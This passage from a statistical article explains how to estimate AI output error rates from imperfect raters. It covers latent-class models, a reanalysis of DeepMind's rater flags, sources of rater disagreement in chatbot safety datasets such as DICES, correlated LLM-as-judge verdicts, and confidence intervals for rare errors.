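Further rounds push A and B to Se = 1 and f = 0, because they never disagreed on these ten items. C ends up with a sensitivity of 0.5, and C's objection to item 3 gets no weight. This is sensible if A and B worked independently. But if both misread the instructions in the same way, C could be the best of the three raters, and the flags would be the same.

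### Counting the unknowns

With R raters and one system, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns: Se and f for each rater, plus π. The data supply 2ᴿ − 1 free numbers, which are the shares of items with each possible pattern of flags, less one because the shares must add up to 100%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set out the count:

| Raters | Unknowns | Free numbers in the data |
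|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two raters are therefore not enough. Assuming that they are equally accurate reduces the unknowns to three, but it also reduces the useful data to two numbers, the average flag rate and the share that both flag. In the earlier reconstruction of DeepMind's agreement figures, these were 11% and 4.5%. All of the following combinations reproduce them exactly:

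| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 2.6% | 18% |
| 0.90 | 6.8% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 7.3% | 4% |

Statisticians call such a model *unidentifiable*. The range would still be 4–27% with a million solutions if the proportions of flags stayed the same, because the problem isn't caused by sample size.

Three raters provide as many independent counts as there are unknowns, but the estimates can still be imprecise, even with a large sample. Walter and Irwig give an example in which three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Each radiologist reported it in 5–7% of the men. The fitted model put the true rate at 5.4%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 10%.

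The model also rated the second radiologist as the least accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.64 against about 0.75 for the others. Walter and Irwig point out that the other two may have made the same mistakes. With three raters, the model has just enough unknowns to fit the data exactly, so the data can't be used to test this. A fourth rater would make a test possible, though it might often miss shared mistakes.

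### Adding a second system

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, made two raters enough by adding a second population with a different true rate. If each rater's Se and f are the same in both populations, the second population adds three numbers to the data but only one unknown, its own π, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

The model was tried on results from two tuberculosis skin tests, both given to two populations. In a school district in the southern United States, 14 of 555 people tested positive on both tests and another 13 on only one. At a sanatorium, 887 of 1,322 tested positive on both. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that each test missed about 3% of cases. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study whose laboratory cultures confirmed tuberculosis,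 the two tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

So the method can recover a rate below 3%, at least under favorable conditions. Both tests were very accurate, and the second population had hundreds of real cases for estimating how often the tests missed one. However, the culture results checked only the missed cases, and false positives matter more when the rate is 2.7%. Hui and Walter wrote that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests on the arm hardly fit that description.

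The populations' true rates must also differ, because two systems with equal rates supply the same information twice. And Se must be larger than f. Without that requirement, every fit has an equally good counterpart with "faulty" and "clean" swapped, in which a 2% error rate becomes 98% and the raters are wrong more often than right.

### The ten models in DeepMind's table

Uesato and colleagues had two ratings of each solution and ten systems with very different flag rates, which is the kind of data the Hui–Walter method needs. They did not fit such a model. The illustration below is calculated from their published table.

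Assume that the two raters are equally accurate and independent. The average flag rate is then π·Se + (1 − π)·f, and the share that both flag is π·Se² + (1 − π)·f². Eliminating π leaves

share both flag = (Se + f)·(average flag rate) − Se·f

This is a straight line, and it doesn't contain the true error rate. If Se and f are the same for all ten systems, the ten pairs of figures should scatter around one line, and its slope and intercept reveal the raters' accuracy. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a slope of 0.43 and an intercept of −0.0104. Solving for the two unknowns gives Se = 0.41 and f = 0.026. The Rogan–Gladen correction then turns each average flag rate into a true rate:

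| Training and choice of solution | Average flag rate | Implied true trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL, majority vote | 19.8% | 45% |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL, ORM | 12.4% | 26% |
| SFT, majority vote | 11.4% | 23% |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL, ORM | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT + PRM-RL, PRM | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT + ORM-RL, ORM | 3.4% | 2.2% |

If these figures are right, raters missed about six in ten errors. The weaker models' true error rates would then be more than twice those reported, while the best models' would be somewhat lower than reported, because about three quarters of the flags against the top model were needless. The low sensitivity is at least plausible, since Uesato and colleagues thought errors behind a correct answer could be subtle.

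The estimates for the best models are fragile, even if every assumption holds. The fit gives all ten points equal weight and ignores sampling error, and a few points strongly affect the result. Leaving out the model with the 19.8% flag rate lowers Se to 0.37 and raises the top model's implied true rate from 2.2% to 3.4%. Leaving out the model with the 5.5% flag rate instead lowers the top model's implied rate to 0.7%. Se stays between 0.37 and 0.45 whichever model is left out, so the rough conclusion that raters missed more than half of the errors is more robust than any of the low rate estimates.

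*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists equal accuracy across populations among the basic assumptions of the Hui–Walter approach. That assumption is doubtful here because better models may well make subtler errors. If raters caught only 20% of the top model's errors, with f still at 2.6%, its true rate would be 4.8%. The method works best when one system is much worse than the other, but that is also when raters are least likely to catch the same share of each one's errors.

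### Different true rates, identical fit

The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because violating it can leave the line unchanged. All the rows in the next table fit the ten pairs of figures equally well. The last three columns give the implied true rates for models with average flag rates of 3.4%, 11.4% and 19.8%.

| What the raters share | Se | f | Model at 3.4% | Model at 11.4% | Model at 19.8% |
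|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.41 | 2.6% | 2.2% | 23% | 45% |
| Missed errors | 0.30 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 32% | 63% |
| Needless flags | 0.41 | 3.4% | 0% | 22% | 44% |

A little sharing is enough to produce these changes. In the second row, some errors are easier to see than others, so both raters catch the same 12% of errors, compared with 9% for independent raters with the same sensitivity. In the third row, any rater is likely to flag certain clean solutions. An oddly worded but harmless line could easily draw a flag from both raters. As a result, both flag about four in a thousand clean solutions, rather than one in a thousand.

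*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed more generally that a wrong assumption about how the tests' mistakes are related biases the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which assumption is wrong.

### How large is the bias?

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulated data with known true values to measure the error from ignoring mistakes that tests share. Each dataset had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four tests were similar and could share mistakes, while the fifth, modelled on a laboratory culture, was unlike them. When the four similar tests tended to miss the same infected people and the fitted model ignored this, it counted the disagreements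 as the culture's errors and underestimated the culture's specificity. Only 8% of the 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value.

Treating the culture as a perfect answer key was even worse, making the other tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low. None of the intervals contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming the tests are independent is still better than wrongly assuming that one of them is perfect. This should worry anyone who scores raters against a single expert, although the simulated culture missed about a third of infections, and a good expert might do better.

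*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which shared mistakes on infected people, at prevalences of 50% and 20%. Both are far above a rare rate such as 2%. Ignoring the shared mistakes usually made those two tests look too sensitive and the prevalence too low. The bias was smaller at 20% prevalence but also harder to detect. The most sensitive check of overall fit found a problem in 66% of datasets, compared with 82% at 50% prevalence. The same check was worse at identifying which tests shared mistakes. It pointed to the correct pair in 12% of datasets and to the other two tests in 65%.

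These simulations leave out the combination that matters most for rare errors, a true rate of a few per cent with shared needless flags. In a simple case, three of the raters described earlier (Se = 0.90, f = 0.03) judge items with a true error rate of 2%, and some feature on 30% of the items leads all three to the same verdict. With unlimited data, a model that assumes independence would estimate the true rate at 2.9%, which is barely better than the 3.0% from a simple majority vote.

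If each rater instead catches only 40% of errors, the same model estimates their sensitivity at 89%. It estimates the true rate at 1.7%, which is close to 2% only because two large mistakes happen to cancel. The model fits the data perfectly in both cases, but the hidden class it finds is the items that everybody flags, and nothing in the data shows that these are the real errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the exact formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

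### Asking one judge ten times

Teams that use a language model as a rater can get more ratings cheaply by asking it the same question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether this helps. They had seven openly available models judge, ten times per item, whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and compared the results with human labels. On a dataset with about as many right as wrong responses, the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Correlated ratings carry less information than their number suggests:

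effective number of ratings = N / [1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

At ρ = 0.8, ten ratings are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no number of further ratings could raise that above 1.25.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted an ordinary latent-class model to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. In all 42, it underestimated how often the judge was wrong. Its 95% interval for the share of wrong responses that the judge accepted never contained the value from the human labels. Because the model assumes that verdicts are independent, ten identical verdicts count as overwhelming evidence, and the judge's estimated error rate is very low.

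Their alternative is a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance and estimates ρ along with its other parameters. On the balanced dataset, its intervals for the same quantity contained the human value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were about 12 times as wide. The model needs at least five ratings per item to estimate ρ reliably in principle. In simulations, it still underestimated the error rates substantially when ρ was 0.75 or more.

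Using several models as judges doesn't guarantee independence either, since they often share training data and weaknesses. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty about the wrong label, even when each judge's accuracy is known exactly. They also prove that the error can persist no matter how many judges are added. Their models, which estimate how the judges' votes depend on each other, outperformed the standard methods on three real datasets.

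### A few known answers

A small answer key can solve much of this problem. According to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd showed in a follow-up paper that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases makes estimates of accuracy insensitive to the model's assumptions about mistakes that raters share.

Zhang and Martinez found something similar for prevalence. They revealed the human labels for 10% of items, and in the settings where the judge was better than chance, the average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. A real team should expect a smaller improvement, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to have the right mix of correct and incorrect responses, which takes knowledge a real team wouldn't have.

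When errors are rare, known answers are far more useful for the worst model's solutions than for the best model's. A tenth of the 200 solutions from DeepMind's top model would be only 20, which would probably contain no errors and so couldn't show how many errors raters miss. If an expert read 50 of the worst model's solutions, a true rate of 45% would mean about 23 errors and a true rate of 63% about 31. That difference would help distinguish the first two rows of the table of equal fits, as long as errors are equally visible in all systems.

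No such shortcut exists for shared needless flags, because distinguishing an f of 2.6% from an f of 3.4% would take thousands of solutions confirmed to be clean.

### Bounds that allow shared mistakes

A team can also make no assumptions about how raters' mistakes are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the flags alone are then consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100%, because the raters might be flagging faulty and clean items in exactly the same way. Assuming that faulty items get at least as many flags as clean ones doesn't help, because it still allows both to get the same number.

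Outside evidence about the raters does help, even if it is only approximate. Suppose checks on known items show that sensitivity is at least Se_min and the false-positive rate is at most f_max. Then

(observed − f_max) / (1 − f_max) ≤ π ≤ observed / Se_min

The upper bound is the true rate if every flag marks a real error and sensitivity is at its lowest. The lower bound is the rate if there are as many needless flags as the evidence allows and no missed errors. These bounds hold however strongly the raters' mistakes are related. They also hold for each system separately, so Se and f can differ between systems as long as they stay within their limits.

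Suppose DeepMind's raters caught at least 40% of errors and wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean solutions. Those limits are invented, since nobody has measured them for these raters. Leaving sampling error aside, they give the following ranges:

| Training and choice of solution | Average flag rate | Possible true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL, ORM | 12.4% | 9.7–31% |
| SFT + final-answer RL, ORM | 3.7% | 0.7–9.3% |
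| SFT + PRM-RL, PRM | 3.8% | 0.8–9.5% |
| SFT + ORM-RL, ORM | 3.4% | 0.4–8.5% |

The model with 12.4% is worse than the other three under any pattern of shared mistakes, but those three can't be ranked against each other. The gap is narrow. If f could be as high as 4%, the worst model's range would start at 8.8% and overlap with the ranges of two of the others.

Chen and colleagues also derive bounds from the reliability of particular verdicts, which adjudication can estimate. For the top model, neither rater flagged 93.2% of the solutions. If an expert established from a sample that at least 99% of those were clean, the true error rate could be at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.932, or 7.7%. For a model with many errors, the flags that raters share give a useful lower limit. Both raters flagged the same 7.9% of the worst model's solutions, so if at least 90% of those flags were right, its true rate would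 be at least 7.1%.

### Choosing between a fitted model and bounds

A fitted latent-class model is worth reporting when at least three raters have worked separately, errors are common in at least one of the systems, and there are some known answers to check it against. Knowing in advance which raters are likely to share mistakes, for instance because they trained together, helps a great deal. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated several realistic patterns of shared mistakes and found that the fitted model did much better than the independence model when it included the pairs that shared mistakes. When the pairs had to be identified from the data, the model performed reasonably well if mistakes were shared only on infected people, but it often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex.

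The gap between Se and f matters too. Across the five Zhang and Martinez settings with a gap between 0.2 and 0.5, even the beta-binomial model's prevalence estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average. The line through DeepMind's figures implies a gap of 0.38. A 12-point error would still leave a true rate of 45% looking high, but it would be six times as large as a true rate of 2%.

For two raters and an error rate of a few per cent, bounds are the better choice. They are wide, but readers can see which limits on Se and f produced them and substitute others. A team that publishes a single fitted rate can offer something similar by also reporting two refits of the model, one where the raters share missed errors and one where they share needless flags.

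## What if the disagreement is not a mistake?

The methods described so far assume that an item either contains an error or doesn't, so two raters who disagree can't both be right. This assumption works for a false step in a calculation but less well for a chatbot's joke, because two attentive people can understand both the joke and the instructions and still disagree about whether the joke is offensive. In such cases, someone has to define "the true error rate" before the term has any meaning.

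### Carelessness, unclear rules and differing values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement about AI safety, each with its own remedy. Its examples come from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that a large and varied group of people rated for safety.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or a misread task. DICES raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply, but some flagged conversations where the user wrote something harmful and the chatbot answered safely. Better instructions and checks on raters reduce such mistakes.

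Other disagreement comes from an ambiguous rule. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot sometimes changed the subject without objecting. Experts labelled these replies safe, but some raters thought it was harmful to let the remark pass. The policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough, so the remedy is to rewrite the policy.

Disagreement can also come from people's values or experience. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% among White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist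 violence in the United States explains the gap. More training wouldn't show that either group had misread the conversation.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the last two sources of disagreement, unclear rules and differing values, overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. A team can still get some evidence about the source of a disagreement by asking its raters again. Careless raters will often correct themselves on a second reading, and disputes over an unclear rule should shrink once the team has rewritten it. Raters who disagree because of their values will tend to take the same side each time.

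### Three definitions of the error rate

For each item, let *q* be the share of the relevant population who would flag it after reading it carefully. If every item has one right answer and careful readers always find it, *q* is either 0 or 1. Otherwise it can lie anywhere in between, and there are at least three reasonable ways to turn it into a rate:

majority rate = share of items with q above 50%

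average rate = average of q over all items

minority rate = share of items with q of at least t, a stated threshold such as 20%

Suppose everyone would flag 2% of model A's outputs and nobody would flag the rest. For model B, suppose 30% of people would flag 10% of the outputs and nobody would flag the rest.

| Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 2% | 3% |
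| Minority, with a 20% threshold | 2% | 10% |

Model B has no errors under the majority definition, but its error rate under the minority definition is five times Model A's. Collecting more ratings can't resolve this conflict, because all six figures are correct.

The average rate also doesn't show whether the same people object each time. If the same 30% of people object to all the contested outputs, they find fault with one output in ten and everyone else with none. If the objectors change from one output to the next, everyone might find fault with about 3%. The average is 3% either way, so a team that wants to know whom a model harms has to calculate separate rates for different groups.

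The usual ways of combining ratings don't always estimate the definition they resemble. If a team picks raters at random from the population, the share of their judgements that are flags estimates the average rate. But a majority vote of three such raters would give model B an error rate of 2.2%, slightly worse than A's, because at least two of the three will belong to the objecting 30% for about a fifth of the contested outputs. Yet most people would flag none of B's outputs.

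Small panels are even less suited to measuring the minority rate. With five raters, a single flag reaches the 20% threshold. If each rater carelessly flags 3% of clean items, about 14% of clean items will get at least one flag, and model A will score almost 16% instead of 2%. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

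Using a latent-class model still involves choosing a definition of error, because the model assumes each item has one true label. Such a model could fit the flags for model B perfectly with a true error rate of 10% and a rater sensitivity of 30%, but it would treat everyone who didn't object to an item it classed as an error as having missed that error.

### What the DICES ratings show

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the collection described in *DICES Dataset* (2023) to study this kind of disagreement. The part with the most ratings per item contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity, and had every rater judge every conversation. It then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

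The remaining 104 raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict counted as "unsafe". By this rule, 33% of all verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and about 6% were "unsure".

An in-house safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary conversations, since Aroyo and colleagues selected provocative ones.

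A statistical model by Homan and colleagues gives better evidence that disagreement is systematic than the lynching example does. The example compares 23 Black raters with 25 White ones on a conversation chosen as an illustration, and chance could produce gaps that large in several of the 350 conversations. Homan and colleagues fitted their model to a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. The model allowed for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse than others.

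Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely. Age also had an effect, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Adding the combinations improved the model's predictions only slightly, so these patterns don't reliably predict what any one person will say.

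Experts also disagree systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, and they all used the same detailed scales. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. Their disagreement on replies about suicide and self-harm was among the highest of any topic.

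One scale rated how clear the AI was about its limits, and one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a two out of five on it. This psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Three raters are too few to show how common either standard is among psychiatrists, but these two were clearly not making random mistakes.

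### When one person would accept either answer

A single rater can also find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most rating forms hide it by requiring one answer, so a rater who would accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" has to pick one.

Suppose 60% of people would accept either answer when asked whether a comment is toxic, and the other 40% firmly consider it harmless. If raters must choose one answer and half of the first group choose "toxic", 30% of all raters flag the comment, so it is fine under the majority definition. If the form lets raters tick every answer they find reasonable, 60% tick "toxic", and the comment counts as an error under the same definition.

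Guerdan and colleagues explored how much this could matter in an early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), using a public collection of online comments. The raters had been forced to choose one label, so the team had to guess what share of those who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The team counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. Raising the guess from 0% to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. They describe the cutoff of one half as "a policy determination", which is also true of the thresholds in the three definitions above.

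Indeterminacy can also mislead a team choosing a language model to replace human raters. A model that answers "no" in unclear cases will seem inaccurate beside people who answer "yes" in them, even if it would mark the same answers as reasonable as they would. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Models selected by the usual method, which compares forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than those selected using every answer that raters found reasonable.

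### The case for a written policy

One response is to give raters a policy and train them to apply it regardless of their own views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call this *prescriptive* annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They contrast it with *descriptive* annotation, which collects raters' own views. They randomly assigned 60 people to three equal groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

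| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| The definition and detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

So a detailed rulebook can remove most of the disagreement, while a short definition may remove none. Whoever wrote the guidelines had already made the contested choices for the third group, so its members didn't necessarily come to share a view of hate speech. Anyone can read those choices and object to them.

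Pinterest takes this approach when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues define the measure by strict agreement with the written policy. If the labelling model flags something unpleasant but just within the rules, the company counts the flag as a measurement error and uses the case to tighten the model's instructions. This makes sense for a company that has to enforce one set of rules on everyone and needs to know whether violations are rising.

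The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers can be read the same way. Jafari and colleagues consider it an irreducible conflict of values, and the psychiatrists might never agree on what an AI *should* say. But their scores would probably have been much closer if the instructions had specified whether a reply must identify itself as coming from an AI.

Strict rules can also produce agreement on something that few people care about. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who worked hard to rate violence in television programmes consistently. They succeeded, but their ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

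### The case for keeping the disagreement

The opposing position is that a single label per item hides whom a model harms. Oesterling and colleagues trained simple, readable models on DICES to predict which conversations each demographic group would call unsafe. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a system on the majority's labels would leave out those objections.

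An automated judge can have the same problem. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a language model can replace a typical human rater without reducing agreement much. They point out that a model can pass while matching a smaller group of raters poorly, and suggest running the test separately for each group when the aim is to represent different perspectives.

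This position is persuasive when outputs affect people differently, but not every isolated flag reflects a minority view. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as containing ratings from all 123 original raters, which would include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. When a careless rater is kept in the data, that person's flags can look like part of a group's perspective, particularly if the group is small.

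A written policy is better for checking compliance, tracking a model across versions or comparing two training methods by a fixed standard. People's own judgements are needed to write the policy and to find out how users will experience the product. A team can also combine the two approaches by reporting the rate of policy violations and the share of *permitted* outputs that at least 20% of any group of users would flag. For model B, if the policy followed the majority, those figures would be at least 0% and 10%.

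### Where arithmetic belongs

Disagreements about arithmetic are mostly mistakes. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks that depend on people's beliefs from tasks with observable answers, such as counting the words in a document, where a differing answer is probably wrong. Whether 80 × 0.2 equals 1.6 has an observable answer. If 30% of raters accept the leaking-boat solution, they have missed an error, and their answers don't need to be preserved as a legitimate perspective.

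In the DeepMind experiment, the disputes that weren't due to carelessness probably came mostly from an unclear rule. The raters' definition of a major mistake doesn't settle whether a blank step counts, or whether a garbled sentence about face masks counts when the arithmetic after it is correct. The team's values matter only when it decides what the rate is for. Someone building a maths tutor might count every sentence that could confuse a child, while someone studying whether a model reasons correctly might ignore clumsy wording. Either rule gives a rate with a definite true value, but raters need to know which rule to apply before they start.

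## How uncertain is a rate based on a handful of errors?

After a team decides what counts as an error, it still has to estimate how much its error rate could vary from sample to sample. Suppose raters who make no mistakes find seven errors in 200 outputs. The observed rate is 3.5%, but true rates from about 1.7% to 7% are reasonably compatible with that count.

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. A method's *coverage* is the share of studies in which its interval actually contains the true rate. The interval that most statistics courses teach has poor coverage when errors are rare.

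### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Write n for the number of items, x for the number of errors and p for the observed rate x/n. The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

The *standard error* is the square root of the observed rate's estimated variance, and it measures the typical distance between the observed and true rates. For seven errors in 200, it is 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.0% to 6.0%.

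The formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few errors gives both a rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. If the sample contains no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For a system with a true error rate of 1%, this will happen in about 13% of samples of 200 outputs.

Adding items doesn't steadily improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true rate of 0.5%, where coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. About 15% of samples of 592 items contain exactly one error, and their intervals miss the true rate because the upper limit is just below 0.5%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that with 600 items, coverage is 93.1% at a true rate of 1% but only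 45.2% at 0.1%.

### Three better intervals

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the standard error that each candidate true rate would produce. It contains every π that satisfies

|p − π| ≤ 1.96·√(π(1 − π)/n)

Solving this for π, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[x + z²/2 ± z·√(x(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For x errors in n items, the centre of the interval is (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is roughly the error rate the team would have found with two more errors and two more clean items. For seven errors in 200 items, the limits are 1.7% and 7.0%.

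The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", works directly with the probabilities of each possible count. Its lower limit is the true rate at which x or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software finds them as points on beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

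upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a description of what is known about the rate before seeing the data. It uses Beta(½, ½), a standard description of ignorance, and updates it with the data. The limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). A Bayesian interval is called a *credible interval*, and it contains the true rate with 95% probability if one accepts the starting description. People often mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals this way too. The table uses Brown and colleagues' version, which adjusts the Jeffreys limits when there are no errors or just one, because coverage otherwise drops when the true rate is near zero.

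| Errors in 200 items | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0% | 0–1.9% | 0–1.8% | 0–1.8% |
| 1 | below 0 to 1.5% | 0.1–2.8% | 0.0–2.8% | 0–2.3% |
| 7 | 1.0–6.0% | 1.7–7.0% | 1.4–7.1% | 1.6–6.7% |

The next table shows how often each interval would contain the true rate in studies of 200 items, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| True error rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys, adjusted |
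|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 87% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 80% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| 2% | 91% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but the intervals are wider. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, puts the average extra width at about 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 items, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and prefer the others. However, the coverage of Wilson's interval falls to roughly 84% when the expected number of errors is about 0.18, which for 200 items means a true rate near 0.09%.

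Wilson's interval is a sensible default for a table of error rates because anyone can calculate it by hand. The exact interval is safer for a claim that a dangerous failure is very rare, because an upper limit that is too low does the most harm there. The choice of interval matters less than the number of errors. McGrath and Burke suggest judging the margin of error relative to the rate, and recommend a margin of 10–50% of the rate. For seven errors in 200, Wilson's interval extends 2.7 percentage points either side of its centre, which is about three quarters of the observed rate of 3.5%.

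### When nobody finds an error

If the true rate is π, the probability that n independent items are all clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time solves

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small π, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, so

π ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Finding no errors in 200 items supports the claim that the true rate is below about 1.5%. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of being wrong is the risk that the true rate is higher. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit solves (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n, or 1.8% for 200 items, as in the table above.

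For the DeepMind model with no shared flags, the rule of three implies that both raters could still flag up to about 1.5% of all correctly answered solutions. The rule also assumes that raters catch every error. If a single rater who catches only 40% of errors flagged nothing in 200 items, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% / 0.40, or about 3.7%.

Many teams use the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the existing items and measures how much the rate varies. This method fails when the original sample contains few or no errors. If none of the 200 items contains an error, none of the new samples will either, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If one item contains an error, about 98% of the new samples will include it between zero and three times, which gives an interval from 0% to 1.5%. The Wilson and exact methods both give an upper limit of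 2.8%.

### How many items make the textbook interval safe?

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to report a standard error with every benchmark score, calculated using the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, averages over many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve, however the individual observations are distributed. Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary scores because the theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions.

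Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in a position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that many evaluations are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. They simulated many tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for models with true accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They did so less often in smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also did badly. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95% at every test size.

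The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, most of which are far from 0% or 100%. Coverage is much lower for rare errors, as the 80% in the table above shows. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a number of questions above which the textbook interval becomes safe. For a rare error, its safety depends on the number of errors one expects to find. A test with 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 0.3% will contain about three errors, so it has much the same problem as a test with 200 questions and a rate of 1.5%.

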